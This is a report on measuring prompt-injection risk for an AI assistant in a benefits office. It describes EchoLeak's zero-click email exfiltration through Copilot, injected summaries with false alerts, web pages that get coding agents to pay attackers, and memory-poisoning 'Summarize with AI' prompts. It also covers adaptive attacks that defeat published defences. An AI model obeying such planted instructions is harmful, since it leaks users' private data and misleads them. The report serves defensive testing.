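The number of automatic detections is a poor measure of how often attacks occur. Microsoft (2026) set up a search for invisible characters that can carry instructions to an AI model. According to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026), detections rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day. The increase came from ordinary financial phishing, in which the senders had used the invisible characters to split words such as "funding" so that spam filters wouldn't recognise them. Reporting the raw count as prompt injection would have wrongly suggested a surge in attacks on AI assistants.

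The best-known inbox attack is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that researchers at Aim Security disclosed in 2025. An attacker could send a worker an email with hidden instructions. When the worker later asked Copilot a question, the retriever could pick up that email along with internal files. The instructions then led the model to put private information into a web address that software fetched automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. The worker didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

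Hive Security describes EchoLeak, a no-click attack of this type on Copilot, and says Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in June 2025, partly by improving the classifier that detects injected instructions. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. EchoLeak therefore proves that such an attack can work against a widely used product, but it isn't evidence of how often these attacks happen.

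It also shows two problems with testing. Copilot already had a classifier for injections, but this injection got past it, so a good score against older attacks would have been misleading. The fix then changed the product without any action by customers, so an office that found the flaw when it tested Copilot in May would have had an outdated and overly pessimistic result by July.

Less dramatic attacks on inboxes continued to work after that fix. Underhill (2026), in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, describes tests by the security company Permiso in which text in an email changed Copilot's summary and could add a false security alert. A worker who distrusts strange emails may still trust a warning in the assistant's own window.

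### Tests with fixed attacks

In a fixed-attack test, the testers use the same hostile text on every system and don't revise it when it fails. The results for current models are fairly reassuring, though they vary widely between systems.

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found and tested them on 13 models, asking each model to summarise the page that contained the injection. They supplied each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for closed commercial models.

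The format mattered as much as the model. Models obeyed 3.9% of the time when given plain text, 1.1% when given the page's code, and 0.2% when given the complete server response. The code shows that a passage is hidden from human readers, and converting the page to plain text removes that clue. The 0.2% figure is misleadingly low because about a quarter of the complete responses produced errors, mostly by being too long for the model. The plain-text figure is probably the relevant one for a retrieval system, since chunks usually contain text without the surrounding code.

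In six runs, a model recognised an attack and obeyed it anyway. In one type of case, the model warned about the page and then returned the output the injection called for. A test that only checks whether the model notices the attack would count these runs as passes.

These injections were found in the wild, many were pranks, and the task gave the models no tools. Attacks made for profit were more successful. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. In one, a page posing as documentation for programmers contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested an agent on the page with 26 different models, and the agent paid when running on 4 of them.

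The other campaign was closer to corpus poisoning. A site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hidden text described the copy as the authoritative version. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the copy as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. Once Zscaler also supplied the genuine site, none of the models accepted the copy as legitimate. The benefits assistant searches the web only when its library has no answer, so it has no trusted page to compare with what it finds.

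Andrews cites Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude for Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without Anthropic's safeguards and 11.2% with them. At the lower rate, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Those figures are more than a year old, and later models have improved. In Andrews's own tests in October 2026, three Claude models working as coding agents found instructions in headers and by default did not act on them.

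The word "default" matters there, because when the user's prompt told the agent to follow the site's directions, it obeyed the hostile header in 7 of 9 runs. An office could create the same weakness in a model that had passed the test by adding a well-meant line to its settings, such as one telling the assistant to follow the steps on official-looking pages.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

A real attacker whose first email fails can send another. Researchers imitate this by letting the attacker study the defence, try a wording and revise it based on the result.

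In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against injection and related attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When the attacks were adapted to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. The original figures were accurate, but only for the attacks used in those tests.

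CanaryRAG's first check had a similar weakness, since it caught nearly all plain requests for private text but missed most disguised ones.

Critics can fairly object that researchers give their attackers unrealistic help. A stranger who emails the benefits office may never learn whether the assistant obeyed, and can't send thousands of variations without someone noticing. The objection is weaker for products that anyone can buy, because an attacker with a personal subscription to the same assistant can practise in private on an invented inbox, then send the office one email with the wording that worked. The office's own settings would still differ, which gives it some protection, but nobody can quantify that protection in advance.

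### Rare attempts and valuable targets

One could argue that an average over ordinary documents is good enough for now because attacks are rare and mostly clumsy. The search results support this for a random web page, as does the low success rate of the injections that people have actually posted. Even if the rate of eight pages per million grew by 32% every three months, the pace Google saw in the malicious category alone, it would reach only about 24 per million after a year.

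The opposing view is that attackers choose the targets that offer the most reward. Google itself takes this view, and expects more attacks as AI systems become able to carry out harmful actions reliably, which makes them more valuable targets, and as attackers use AI to reduce their costs.

The clearest evidence that rewards motivate people to plant hostile text comes from advertising. Microsoft found more than 50 different hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". When a user clicked a button, the prompt instructed the assistant to save a note that the company was a trusted source or should be recommended first. A saved note could bias answers long after the user had left the page. Free software makes the prompts easy to produce, and a company gains from them without stealing anything.

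Attackers have also begun to attempt theft. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint found one page with full instructions for a PayPal payment and another that steered agents towards a donation link. A third injection, found on many pages, seemed to be a test, possibly to identify vulnerable AI systems before a more serious attack.

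Attackers seem to need both something to gain and a place to add their own text. Khodayari and colleagues found relatively high rates on sites for job listings, shopping and web hosting, even among popular sites, but low rates in banking, despite the money there. They suggest that banks control their sites more tightly. Job boards publish text from strangers, so an applicant can put an instruction for a screening system into a posting or profile with almost no effort.

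Present evidence suggests that the reassuring view is right about the average web page but a poor guide to any particular system. The case that reward attracts attacks rests mostly on individual examples, many of them from companies that sell defences against these attacks, and none of those reports includes a total from which to calculate a rate. But the examples are real and cluster where one would expect. A count of pranks across 1.2 billion pages doesn't measure how many people want to get at the bank details in the benefits office's inbox.

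The risk to the office therefore differs by source. Few people can add to its library, and an outsider would gain little by doing so, so careful publishing rules may be enough. The web is riskier because a firm that charges carers for help with a free application would gain from appearing in the assistant's answers. Anyone can send email to the inbox, which also holds valuable files, so the office should rely least on a measured average there and most on limits that hold whatever an email contains.

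### What an attack test can support

Testers can still learn a good deal by attacking a system before release. A successful attack proves that the system has a vulnerability and usually shows where it is, but the result is much harder to interpret when the system withstands every attack.

If an assistant answers 300 ordinary questions correctly, testers can put a 1% limit on its error rate. The same limit would be misleading after 300 failed attacks on the assistant, because it depends on future attacks resembling a random sample of those the testers tried, and attackers do not choose at random.

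Suppose there are 1,000 plausible wordings and exactly one works. Testers who try 300 of them at random have a 70% chance of missing it. If they miss it, they will report no successes, and the true average success rate across all the wordings is only 0.1%. An attacker who practises until they find the one that works will then use it every time and have a success rate of 100%.

Averages can mislead even when testers find an attack that works. Suppose they try 20 attacks 15 times each. One succeeds 12 times and the others never do. The average success rate is 12 out of 300, or 4%, which would satisfy a limit of 5%. The relevant rate is the working attack's 80%, because anyone who discovers that attack will stop using the other 19. Testers should therefore report the result for each attack, with the worst one first.

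A careful statement of a pass might read, "On 3 March 2026, none of 300 attempts with these 20 attacks made this configuration send a file to an outside address." The details belong in the statement because each can change the result. A change of prompt led to Andrews's 7 obedient runs out of 9, and page format had a large effect in the study by Khodayari and colleagues. Testers should also report whether they knew how the defence worked and how many times they could revise an attack, since a pass after testers have spent a week revising their attacks is far better evidence than a pass against a list of attacks from the internet.

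The date matters because the attacks keep changing. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes injection as a problem that engineers can't solve permanently. The office could rerun its collection of attacks every night, using harmless planted instructions, to check whether an update had reopened an old vulnerability. To look for new ones, it would need people to try to break into the system, and it should bring them back when it adds a tool, when its supplier changes the model, or when someone publishes an attack on a similar product.
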